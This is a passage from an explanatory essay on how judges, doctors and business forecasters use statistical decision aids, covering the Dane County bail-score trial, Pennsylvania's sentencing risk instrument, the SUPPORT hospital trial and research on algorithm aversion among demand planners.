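The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the study with partial funding from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that had paid for the PSA's development. The researchers tracked missed court dates, new arrests, new violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended, and measures of racial fairness. As the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) announced, the county made the score available in all cases of people in custody from January 2020, four years before the final results.

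*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (PNAS, 2025), is the most detailed analysis of the decisions. It uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

### Small shifts in both directions

Ben-Michael and colleagues give counts comparing the commissioner's decisions with the recommendation, which existed for every case whether or not he saw it.

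| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail where the recommendation was a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail where the recommendation was cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge overrode the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases in which he saw it. The often-quoted figure of about 30% comes from the cases in which he had not seen it, so it measures how often he disagreed with the recommendation rather than how often he overrode it.

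The overall rate of cash bail barely changed because the score made him harsher on some people and more lenient with others. Anyone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that he had ignored the score. Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when he had the printout.

The final report, which Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise, confirms the shift with the full data. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58% when he did not. But the share of cases that led to a new arrest was similar, at 28% with the score and 27% without it. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

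### Selective labels

Similar outcomes do not prove that the decisions were equally good, so Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated how often the decisions were wrong in either of two ways. A commissioner can give a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers cannot observe the second error directly, because they never see what a person given cash bail would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study also determines which outcomes researchers see.

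Randomisation solves part of the problem. The numbers below come from *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of nearly the same data.

1. Without the score, 22.4% of arrestees received a signature bond and were arrested again. With the score, 21.3% did. This error became less common by 1.1 percentage points.
2. Without the score, 52.4% received a signature bond and were not arrested again. With the score, 53.1% did.
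3. Some unknown share of all arrestees, S, would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because the case number decided who was in which group, S should be the same in both, apart from chance.
4. Everyone in S received either a signature bond, and so appears in step 2, or unnecessary cash bail. The rate of unnecessary cash bail was therefore S − 52.4% without the score and S − 53.1% with it.
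5. Subtracting one from the other removes S. Unnecessary cash bail became less common by 0.7 points, although its actual rate in either group remains unknown.

The two kinds of error together fell by a little under two points, with a margin of error of about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data, adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics, and also found no significant change in accuracy. Imai's slides on the same analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), show similar results for missed court dates and violent arrests. The trial gives no sign of a large benefit, but a trial of this size could easily miss a gain of three or four points.

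The subtraction in step 5 works only if the score affects what arrestees do solely through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that arrestees did not know whether the commissioner had the recommendation, but according to the interim report, he usually mentioned it when announcing his decision with the arrestee in the room. The score could also have affected behaviour through supervision. Unless the commissioner specified a level, the county's pretrial office took it from the recommendation in cases with the score and used its own judgement in the rest, so two people with the same bond could have had different supervision. The resulting error is probably small, but the method cannot remove it.

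### Following the recommendation alone

No group in the trial had its bail set by the recommendation alone, so the recommendation's performance can only be estimated within limits. The commissioner did not see the score in 943 cases. In 659 of these, he and the recommendation agreed, so they were right or wrong together. In 195, he gave a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail, and the records show what these people then did. In the other 89, he required cash when the recommendation was a signature bond, and nobody knows what these people would have done on a signature bond.

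Suppose that 40% of the 195 were arrested again. Following the recommendation would have been right for those 78 people and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on the other 117. If all 89 people whose outcomes are missing would have stayed out of trouble, the recommendation would have spared them unnecessary cash bail, but it would still have imposed it on 28 more people overall than the commissioner did. Counting both kinds of error, it would have made 50 fewer errors than he did. If all 89 would have been arrested again, it would have made 128 more. Researchers call these two limits bounds. Combining the two halves of the trial narrows them, because the commissioner agreed with the recommendation more often when he saw it, which left fewer outcomes unknown.

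The real bounds led to a similar conclusion. With new arrests as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation alone produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did, with no clear difference in signature bonds followed by an arrest. Its total error rate was also significantly higher than his when the outcome was missed court dates or violent arrests.

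This result partly reflects where the county set its cut-offs. If both errors count equally, cash bail is right only for someone with a more than 50% chance of being arrested again. About 30% of those released on a signature bond were arrested again. A set of rules that recommends cash bail for more than a third of arrestees will therefore look too harsh unless the score separates high-risk from low-risk people very well. The researchers also tried other weights. The commissioner did better than the recommendation when unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest. At the lower weights they tried, neither was clearly better.

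They also looked for cases in which the commissioner would benefit from seeing the recommendation. Most involved people with the violence flag and fairly high scores on both scales, and showing the recommendation only in those cases would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point. Llama 3, an early open-source language model, was also harsher than the commissioner. It received only the PSA's inputs, without the police account or the lawyers' arguments, so its result is little evidence of what a current model could do with the whole file.

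### Why a score he liked made so little difference

Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted the vast majority of the hearings, told the researchers in December 2019 that the score was "the best tool I have" and that it improved his decisions. When asked, he said he would be astonished if it turned out to have had no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail. The Dane County trial did not detect a benefit. This is the reverse of what happened in Philadelphia, where clinicians had a low opinion of an alarm that did change what they did.

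Distrust of the score as a whole therefore does not explain the result, though Hanson used some parts of the printout more than others. He started with the score for missing court and the missed court dates it was based on. He then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and read the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought was too coarse, or to the recommendation, which he suspected was based more on a debate about community standards than on evidence. His agreement with the recommendation is therefore an imperfect measure of how much he used the printout. Some of the printout's value may have been in the criminal record, since the court staff's search was sometimes more thorough than the prosecutor's.

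Hanson also said that the score used most of the factors he considered important. That may be why he liked it, but it also suggests that the score overlapped heavily with what he already knew. He thought that as he grew familiar with the score, he became better at guessing it in cases where he could not see it. If he was right, he had some of the score's information even in those cases, so the trial understated the score's effect.

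A hearing described by the Associated Press (2019) shows when a score is likely to change a decision. A man accused of throwing a woman to the floor and punching her had also missed a court date. Asmus, the presiding official, said it was "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, in line with the PSA. A modestly informative score can change the decision only in a case already near the threshold, where the two choices have almost the same expected value, so even a correct change gains little.

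Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of any effect on outcomes, and describe both as best guesses. One is that the score did not classify risk well in Dane County. Among people who were out of jail for at least part of the period, the share who missed court rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. If so, the score added little information beyond what the court already had.

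Their other explanation is that bail had little effect on arrestees' behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not with, for example, low cash bail. The score raised agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. If 5% of the arrestees affected by those changed decisions responded to bail, the score altered the behaviour of about three arrestees in a thousand, not always for the better, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect. Even a perfect forecast would have had almost no effect on crime through this decision, so the outcome figures alone cannot show whether the score was informative.

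The low response to bail also raises a problem for the accuracy measure, which counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose asking whether each person would be arrested under each decision. Some people would be arrested under both, some under neither, some only after cash bail, and some only after a signature bond. Cash bail prevents arrests only in the last group, which an ordinary risk score does not identify.

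### Judges in other courts

Studies of other courts are less favourable to judges. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who found that machine-learning models could predict missed court dates in New York City better than judges did, and well enough for courts to jail fewer people and reduce racial disparities. They estimated that jailing the same number of people, but choosing them by the algorithm's ranking, would have cut missed court dates by up to about a quarter.

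Kleinberg and colleagues had no experiment, but the city's judges differed in leniency and received broadly similar cases. If one judge releases 80% of defendants and another releases 90%, the behaviour of the additional 10% suggests how some of the defendants detained by the stricter judge would have behaved if released. This partly fills in the missing labels, but it relies on assumptions about how judges choose whom to release. A randomised trial can avoid those assumptions.

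Rambachan, also studying New York, estimated that at least a fifth of judges made systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, given the characteristics on record. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, and found that about nine in ten did worse with their overrides than the algorithm would have done. The rest did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

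Differences between the tools explain some of the contrast with Dane County. The New York model combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, while the PSA adds up a few rounded weights. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite a review that found AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. They also find mixed evidence that machine learning beats simpler formulas on this kind of data, so a better model might not have changed the result much.

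Which judges took part matters at least as much. Hanson made most of the decisions in the trial, and if one judge in ten overrides an algorithm well, he may be one of them. With more cases, researchers could measure his behaviour more precisely, but they would learn nothing about judges elsewhere. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the score in different ways, because the estimated effect of an aid depends on who uses it.

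The studies also address different questions. Kleinberg and colleagues asked what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judge while the number of people in jail stayed the same. In Dane County, the algorithm only gave advice, and its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. Judges may also have reasons to override an accurate forecast. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that judges in Virginia sentenced young defendants leniently despite their high risk scores. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people also think it makes an offender less blameworthy.

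A second trial of the PSA suggests how much the setting matters. Imai and colleagues describe 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges set bail from paper files, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers. The judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. They released 18% of people without requiring cash bail when they didn't have the score, and 24% when they did.

The Utah figures also allow a rough test of whether the recommendation adds information to the judges' own assessments. Among people released by judges who had not seen the score, 9.8% of those recommended for release were rearrested within two years, compared with 17.4% of the others. The recommendation therefore distinguished between people whom the judges had treated alike, although a yes-or-no decision does not record any doubts a judge may have had.

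By the same calculation as for Dane County, showing the score in Utah reduced unnecessary cash bail by about 4.5 cases per 100 arrestees and added about 0.8 releases followed by a rearrest. If the two outcomes are weighted equally, that is a clear gain over the human alone, but most of it comes from leniency. Rearrest was uncommon enough that releasing the same number of extra people at random would probably also have counted as an improvement.

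## A sentencing tool in Pennsylvania and survival estimates in five hospitals

The commissioner in Dane County had the bail score in front of him when he set bail. Many decision aids don't inform a decision so directly. Their output may be on a form that nobody reads, or may concern a choice the expert made long ago. The expert can then truthfully report that the aid added nothing, even if its forecast was good. Judges in Pennsylvania had this complaint about a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. Three decades earlier, researchers gave doctors in five American hospitals good survival estimates for very ill patients and found that the patients' care did not change.

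### From a risk score to a text box

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's Sentencing Commission to develop a risk assessment tool that would help judges identify candidates for alternatives to prison. The Commission introduced the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument ten years later. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes how the tool works and what happened during its development.

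The instrument adds up points for a defendant's age, gender, earlier convictions, current offence and juvenile record. For example, a defendant under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The total, which runs from 0 to 18, puts the defendant in a low-, typical- or high-risk group for reconviction within three years of leaving prison.

Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public statements about the tool, most of them hostile. Civil liberties groups, academics and community organisations argued that it would perpetuate racial bias, and probation officers objected to the extra work. The law still required a tool, so the Commission removed the most controversial parts. It switched from predicting arrests to predicting convictions, because arrests partly reflect whom the police choose to stop. It dropped a separate scale for violent crime after outside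 auditors found too many false positives. An earlier version would have shown judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version prints "Additional Information" in a small box on the sentencing guideline form if the defendant is at low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise.

"Additional Information" is a suggestion that the judge order a presentence report, the probation department's account of the defendant's background. The score can therefore affect a sentence only if the judge notices the box, orders a report she would not otherwise have ordered, and finds something in it that changes her mind.

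The box also leaves out much of the information in the score. Suppose that among 100 defendants, 5 of the 25 at low risk will be convicted again, as will 20 of the 50 at typical risk and 15 of the 25 at high risk. The forms for the low- and high-risk groups show "Additional Information", and the forms for the typical group show "NA". Each label therefore covers 50 people, of whom 20 will be convicted again. The score separates these defendants well, but a judge who sees only the box learns nothing about their risk. In practice she can often guess a defendant's group from facts she already had, since a 55-year-old with no record, for example, is unlikely to be at high risk.

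### What the judges said about it

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former Commission staff members. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Five judges called the instrument "useless" or "worthless".

Some judges did not know where to find the tool. One wondered whether the information would come by email or as "a winter weather alert". Another did not believe the county used such a tool, and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. All but two held some mistaken belief about it, for example that it showed them risk scores. The Commission had planned six months of training for 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. One judge was attending an online training session in the background while talking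 to Pruss, so training might not have helped much anyway.

Better publicity would not have solved the other problem. The instrument was meant to help judges decide whether to order a report, but they already had their own practices and none wanted to change them. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. More than half said they would have preferred other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending.

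Following the suggestion could also have done harm. A presentence report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence may spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep someone there for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Good's proof assumes that information is free, but here getting it could have meant more jail time for the defendant and more work for the probation department. One probation officer had feared a flood of requests and was relieved that none came.

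### Organisational causes and distrust

Pruss argues that organisational causes explain this case better than algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow algorithmic advice that researchers often cite. She identifies three: each county's settled habits about presentence reports, the changes the Commission made under pressure, and the poor flow of information to judges. Her best evidence comes from four judges who strongly supported risk assessment in general, only one of whom regularly consulted this instrument. Some served in counties where the presentence reports already included a more detailed assessment, and one self-described "cheerleader" for such tools called the local one "shinier and faster". A general distrust of algorithms cannot explain why these supporters made so little use of the state's tool, or why a judge who did not know it existed did not use it.

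Many of the judges did have doubts, however. One said in the first ten seconds of the interview that he or she had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". About half worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity. Others feared racial bias or thought that experienced judges had no need of a score. Nine said that judges don't like being told what to do, though none of the nine thought this applied to them. Pruss treats these objections as secondary, partly because they tended to come up later in the interview, when she asked about concerns. The order is weak evidence, because it may reflect her questions. It is also easier to tell an interviewer that a tool is useless than to admit resenting a limit on one's power.

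The counties with the more detailed assessment pose a harder problem for Pruss's argument. Delivery was much better there, because judges routinely received the assessment in a document they had ordered. Yet they said that even these reports had never dramatically changed their minds about a sentence. Most judges also said that the risk of reoffending was not central to their sentencing, except for sex crimes. They cared more about whether a defendant was becoming more violent, had a job or used drugs. A score in plain view might therefore have changed little. Pruss's interviews explain why the text box had almost no chance of working, but they don't show that better delivery would have been enough.

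Of the 86 judges she approached, 15 (17%) agreed to an interview. The low response rate probably matters little to the question of whether judges used the instrument, since judges interested in risk assessment were more likely to agree, and some of the others said they declined because they knew nothing about the tool. It could matter a good deal to the question of why judges ignored it, because those most hostile to algorithms may have been the least willing to spend an hour discussing one.

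Pruss also discloses that she campaigns against the use of such technology in criminal justice and that two consultants from the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration helped her plan the interviews. She concludes that states should abandon risk assessment instruments. A researcher with these views might accept too readily that a tool is worthless. But the Sentencing Commission had an interest in showing that the tool was useful, and by Pruss's account its own analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports. The tool was introduced in the first months of the pandemic, when courts were not working normally, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is hard to reconcile with both the data and the interviews.

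### Virginia, where judges saw the scores

Virginia has used risk assessment at sentencing for longer than Pennsylvania, and its judges see the result. Its tool scores people convicted of drug and property offences and recommends the lowest-risk ones for an alternative to jail or prison. Pruss cites Garrett and Monahan (2020), who found that the state's judges differed widely in their attitudes to the tool and in how far they followed it. In 2016, 46% of the offenders who qualified for an assessment scored as low-risk, and 42% of those received an alternative sentence. Some of them would have received one without the tool, so the 42% figure does not measure its influence.

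A strong majority of the Virginia judges who answered a survey agreed that judges should consider the risk of reoffending when sentencing eligible offenders. One dissenter reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." But a strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison, and the use of alternative sentences varied with the local supply of treatment. A judge may believe a low score completely and still have nowhere but prison to send the defendant. The lack of alternatives, rather than distrust or a lack of information, could then lead her to say that the score made no difference.

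Stevenson and Doleac (2021) give evidence that the Virginia scores did change decisions. They found sharp differences in sentencing between defendants on either side of the cut-off for the low-risk category. People one point apart have nearly the same risk, so the judges were probably responding to the category itself. The changes were not always those that reformers wanted. Judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, but their leniency towards young defendants kept the tool from lengthening that group's sentences. A visible category can therefore influence judges as a group even when some of them scoff at it, but the Virginia results give little reason to assume that this influence improves sentencing.

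### Survival estimates for the seriously ill

The hospital doctors received the full forecast, which avoids one weakness of the Pennsylvania tool. The Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT) took place in five teaching hospitals and cost $29 million. It enrolled adults with life-threatening conditions such as coma, heart failure and advanced lung cancer, and 47% of them died within six months.

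*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, a 1995 *JAMA* paper by Connors, Dawson and colleagues, describes a first phase of two years in which the researchers observed 4,301 patients without intervening. When a patient preferred not to be resuscitated, only 47% of doctors knew it. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. Of the patients who died, 38% had spent at least ten days in intensive care. The researchers thought doctors and families would make different choices if they had better forecasts and talked to each other sooner.

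They tested this idea in a controlled trial with another 4,804 patients, randomising doctors by specialty group. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of the patient's chance of surviving to each day over the next six months, the likely outcome of resuscitation, and the risk of severe disability at two months. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, family, doctor and hospital staff to find out what the patient wanted and encourage planning. The control group received usual care.

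Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995), in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, built the forecasts from the diagnosis, age, time already spent in hospital, the presence of cancer, neurological function and 11 physiological measurements. For survival to six months, the model had an AUROC of 0.78, and the doctors' own estimates did equally well. Combining the two raised the figure to 0.82. The model therefore had some incremental signal for these doctors, who also had information that was not in the model. However, the researchers combined the estimates themselves, and a busy doctor may not have done it as well.

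*Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* compared the doctors' and the model's survival estimates for 1,757 of the cancer patients. The 484 doctors' average estimate, the model's average estimate and the actual survival rate were almost identical. For individual patients, the doctor's estimate was higher than the model's about as often as it was lower. The doctors as a group were therefore not too optimistic, and the model could help only by changing their view of particular patients.

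Connors and colleagues found no improvement in any of the outcomes they had targeted. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups.

| Result | Intervention compared with control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Writing or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15) |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 (0.99 to 1.49) |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |
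| Reported pain | 1.15 (1.00 to 1.33) |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 (0.99 to 1.12) |

The confidence intervals for resuscitation orders and for days in intensive care exclude a large effect. Doctors may have become somewhat better informed about their patients' wishes, but the evidence is borderline. If anything, patients in the intervention group reported slightly more pain. In that group, 40% of patients discussed their preferences about resuscitation, compared with 37% in the control group.

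Like the Philadelphia sepsis alarm, SUPPORT combined a forecast with human effort. Separating their effects matters less here because the combination failed. If the estimates alone had changed care substantially, the combination would have too, unless the nurses undid the effect.

### Why good estimates changed nothing

The survival estimates usually arrived on time, so late delivery is not the main explanation. *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention* (Murphy, Kreling and colleagues, 2000) reports that they reached the medical team on time in 83% of cases on the third day. The nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with each patient and 3.5 with the doctors. But for 56% of patients, the nurses could not obtain the patient's own preferences in the first week. For the rest, they got that information to the team on time in only 39% of cases, although interviews with relatives or other representatives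 partly filled the gap. The intervention was therefore most reliable at delivering survival forecasts, which doctors could already make fairly accurately, while the patients' wishes, which half of the doctors did not know, often arrived late or not at all.

A team that receives a report may also not discuss it with the patient. *Decision-Making and Outcomes of Prolonged ICU Stays in Seriously Ill Patients* looked at SUPPORT patients who spent a long time in intensive care. Fewer than 40% of these patients or the people speaking for them said that a doctor had talked to them about the prognosis or their preferences for life-sustaining treatment.

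The same study points to another cause, the threshold at which a doctor would act. On the third day, these patients' predicted chance of living six months averaged 46%, and 45% of them lived that long. The forecast was almost exactly right on average, but few doctors or families would give up treatment at those odds. By the fourteenth day the average prediction was still 47%. Suppose a doctor would raise the question of stopping treatment only if the chance of survival fell below 10%. Only one in five patients who stayed in intensive care for at least 14 days ever had an estimate that low, so the reports would never have prompted her to raise it for the rest.

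She would also gain little by waiting for the forecast to get worse. *Prognoses of Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients on the Days Before Death* reports that patients' median predicted chance of living another two months was 51% a week before they died. By the day before death the median had fallen to 17%, but it was still 62% for patients with heart failure. Doctors' own estimates were similar. Families who wait until the numbers are hopeless will usually have that conversation in the last day or two, if they have it at all.

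Rubenfeld makes a similar point about intensive care in *Hippocrates in the ICU*. These models aim to be accurate across the whole range of risk, but accuracy at low and middle risk is unlikely to affect a decision to continue treatment that has already begun. He thought simple rules that identify patients with almost no chance of survival would be more useful. For example, none of an estimated 398 bone marrow transplant patients on ventilators with certain combinations of organ failure survived. He also describes a survey in which intensive care clinicians read case descriptions that included a computed prediction of survival. For many of the cases, as many clinicians chose comfort care as chose full treatment. Since they read the same descriptions and predictions, they probably disagreed about the threshold for comfort care or about what the patient would want.

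Commentators proposed many other reasons for SUPPORT's failure. Moskowitz and Nelson (1995), in *The Best Laid Plans*, asked whether the intervention was faulty, doctors were too resistant to change, or the thinking behind the study was wrong. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted the published explanations into 11 groups. Some concerned integration: doctors could too easily ignore a nurse, the approach was too polite, it bypassed the primary care physician, or it began too late in the illness. Others were that the study had measured the wrong outcomes, or that usual care had no serious flaw for the intervention to correct. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the groups and judged each inadequate to explain the failure. Several of these researchers had worked on SUPPORT and were in effect assessing their own design. Causes that were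 each inadequate may also have been enough in combination to explain the failure.

They left the eleventh explanation, that SUPPORT was wrong to rely on better decisions about individual patients, to a companion paper, *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions*. In it, Lynn, Arkes and colleagues (2000) argue that routine practice and social expectations shape the care of dying patients more than deliberate choices do. Reformers would then achieve more by changing the routines or the way hospitals are paid. One piece of evidence for this view, from Zhong and Lynn, is that where patients died depended strikingly on how many hospital beds were available locally. A patient who can't breathe goes on a ventilator and then stays in intensive care, without anyone choosing between two plans. If this view is right, SUPPORT's estimates, like Pennsylvania's text box, were advice for a decision that hardly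 anyone was making.

This is plausible, but SUPPORT did not vary the routines, so it could not test the idea. Later history supports it only in part. Ken Covinsky, who worked on SUPPORT data as a young researcher, looked back on the study in GeriPal's *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 Years Later* (2010). Palliative care programmes, which specialise in comfort and difficult conversations, had become very common in hospitals, and many more patients used hospices. But most hospice patients still entered less than two weeks before they died, and Covinsky suspected that communication and pain control were not much better than before.

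### Asking for a conversation

If doctors already forecast well but seldom reach a decision point, an aid might do more by creating one. In one experiment, 68% of intensive care doctors who documented a patient's prognosis told his daughter that he was sick enough to die, compared with 43% of those who did not document it. But only 13% of each group offered her the option of comfort-focused care.

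Some hospitals have therefore tied the forecast to a specific action. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* describes how City of Hope, an American cancer centre, added a compulsory question to the software its oncologists use for each course of drug treatment. For patients with metastatic tumours, oncologists must say whether they would be surprised if the patient died within three months. The answer is meant to prompt a talk about the benefits and burdens of more treatment while someone is deciding whether to give it.

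A large randomised trial tested a prompt of this sort in hospitals. As NEJM Journal Watch reports, it enrolled 2,500 patients who were at least 80 years old, or at least 55 with a chronic condition such as dementia, heart disease or a cancer with a poor prognosis. For patients in the intervention group, the electronic health record generated a one-page guide, which was emailed to the treating team to prompt a goals-of-care discussion, a conversation about what the patient wants treatment to achieve. SUPPORT had supplied a forecast for each of 180 days and left doctors to work out what to do with it. The newer guide prompted a single action that the team was able to take, and it did not require a specially trained nurse at the bedside.

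Clinicians recorded significantly more of these discussions in the intervention group, according to CAPC's *Intervention to Promote Communication About Goals of Care for Hospitalized Patients*, and the effect was larger for patients from racial and ethnic minorities. NEJM Journal Watch calls the overall effect modest. Conversations about resuscitation were also slightly more common in SUPPORT's intervention group, so the redesign may have achieved only a little more, though the two trials measured different things. A note in the record is good evidence that a clinician had a discussion she would otherwise have put off, but much weaker evidence that the patient had less pain or received the care he wanted. Because the guide was a reminder to talk, a doctor could act on it and still truthfully say that she had learned nothing new about her patient's chances.

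## Business forecasters who overrule the statistical forecast

Demand planners forecast how much of each product a company will sell. They get much better feedback than doctors and judges, who rarely find out what would have happened if they had decided the other way. The company can keep both the software's forecast and the planner's revised one, and a few weeks later it has the sales figures too. Researchers can therefore score thousands of overrides against the forecasts they replaced.

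Forecasting software estimates the usual level, trend and seasonal pattern of a product's past sales, filters out random variation, and projects the result forward. It often has no data on next month's promotion or a rival's price cut, so a planner reviews the forecast and may change it, alone or in a meeting with colleagues. The company uses the final figure to decide how much to make or order.

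### Sixty thousand forecasts from four companies

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain. A companion article, Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), describes them as a food company, a pharmaceutical subsidiary, a maker of own-label cleaning products and a national retailer. Planners changed 75% of the software's forecasts on average, and 91% at the food company. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8%, but they had over 26,000 forecasts to get through each week.

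Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 units and the planner raises this to 650. Her change makes the forecast more accurate only if the company sells more than 625 units.

| Actual sales | Error of the software's 600 | Error of the planner's 650 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 70 | She moved in the wrong direction |
| 610 | 10 | 40 | She moved in the right direction, but too far |
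| 640 | 40 | 10 | She improved the forecast |

If a planner raises the software's sales forecast, and the midpoint between its forecast and hers is 625, her change improves accuracy only if sales exceed 625. A planner can therefore be right that sales will be higher than the software's forecast and still make the forecast worse.

Outside the retailer, the changes cut the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 percentage points. Large changes tended to help, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make a large change only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. They thought that planners made many of the small changes just to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, before they get tired.

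The direction of a change mattered even more. Downward changes were much more likely to improve the forecast than upward ones, and at the companies other than the retailer, over a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. If those companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. Distrust of the software could explain why planners changed so many forecasts, but not why their upward changes did so much worse. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

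Planners may also have been guarding against empty shelves. The retailer's upward changes raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but its forecasters were often choosing a safe stock level rather than predicting the most likely sales. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. An error score counts this as a mistake even if it was sensible, which is a case of measurement failure. However, the retailer had never defined what its "forecasts" meant, so other managers could easily have misread them.

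The same habit may exist elsewhere. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, cite experiments in which people built stock targets into their forecasts even when asked to predict the most likely demand. In their own experiment with 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, a high target led to more overforecasting during promotions. Some of the apparent optimism at the other three companies may therefore have been caution about running out of stock.

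### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known evidence that people distrust forecasting software comes from laboratory studies. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people predicted either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the results of the model's forecasts, a human's, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or the human's. The human was the participant in most of the studies and another person in one.

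The model was more accurate every time. Human errors were 15% to 29% larger in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen both the model's and the human's forecasts, 83% of whom had watched the model beat the human. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this algorithm aversion to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

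In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers told people that a model's predictions of students' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and they made better forecasts as a result. The size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. In a second study, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles and 68% when they could move them by up to two. Those with the two-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. Making small changes may also have made planners in the British companies more willing to use their software. If so, banning such changes might save time but make planners less willing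 to use it.

The participants were students and online workers, and other experiments with lay people found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people for an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise. They measured the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that people moved. Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50%. When people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, they gave the same advice a weight of 45% if it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 30% if it was labelled as coming from other people. In a later experiment using the airline task, 66% preferred to bet on an algorithm's estimate over their own.

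The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who had seen no forecasts were also fairly willing to use the model. Planners see the software's errors every month, which makes their situation less favourable to trusting it. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, adds that rare large errors are especially memorable and can reduce trust in a forecast more than they should.

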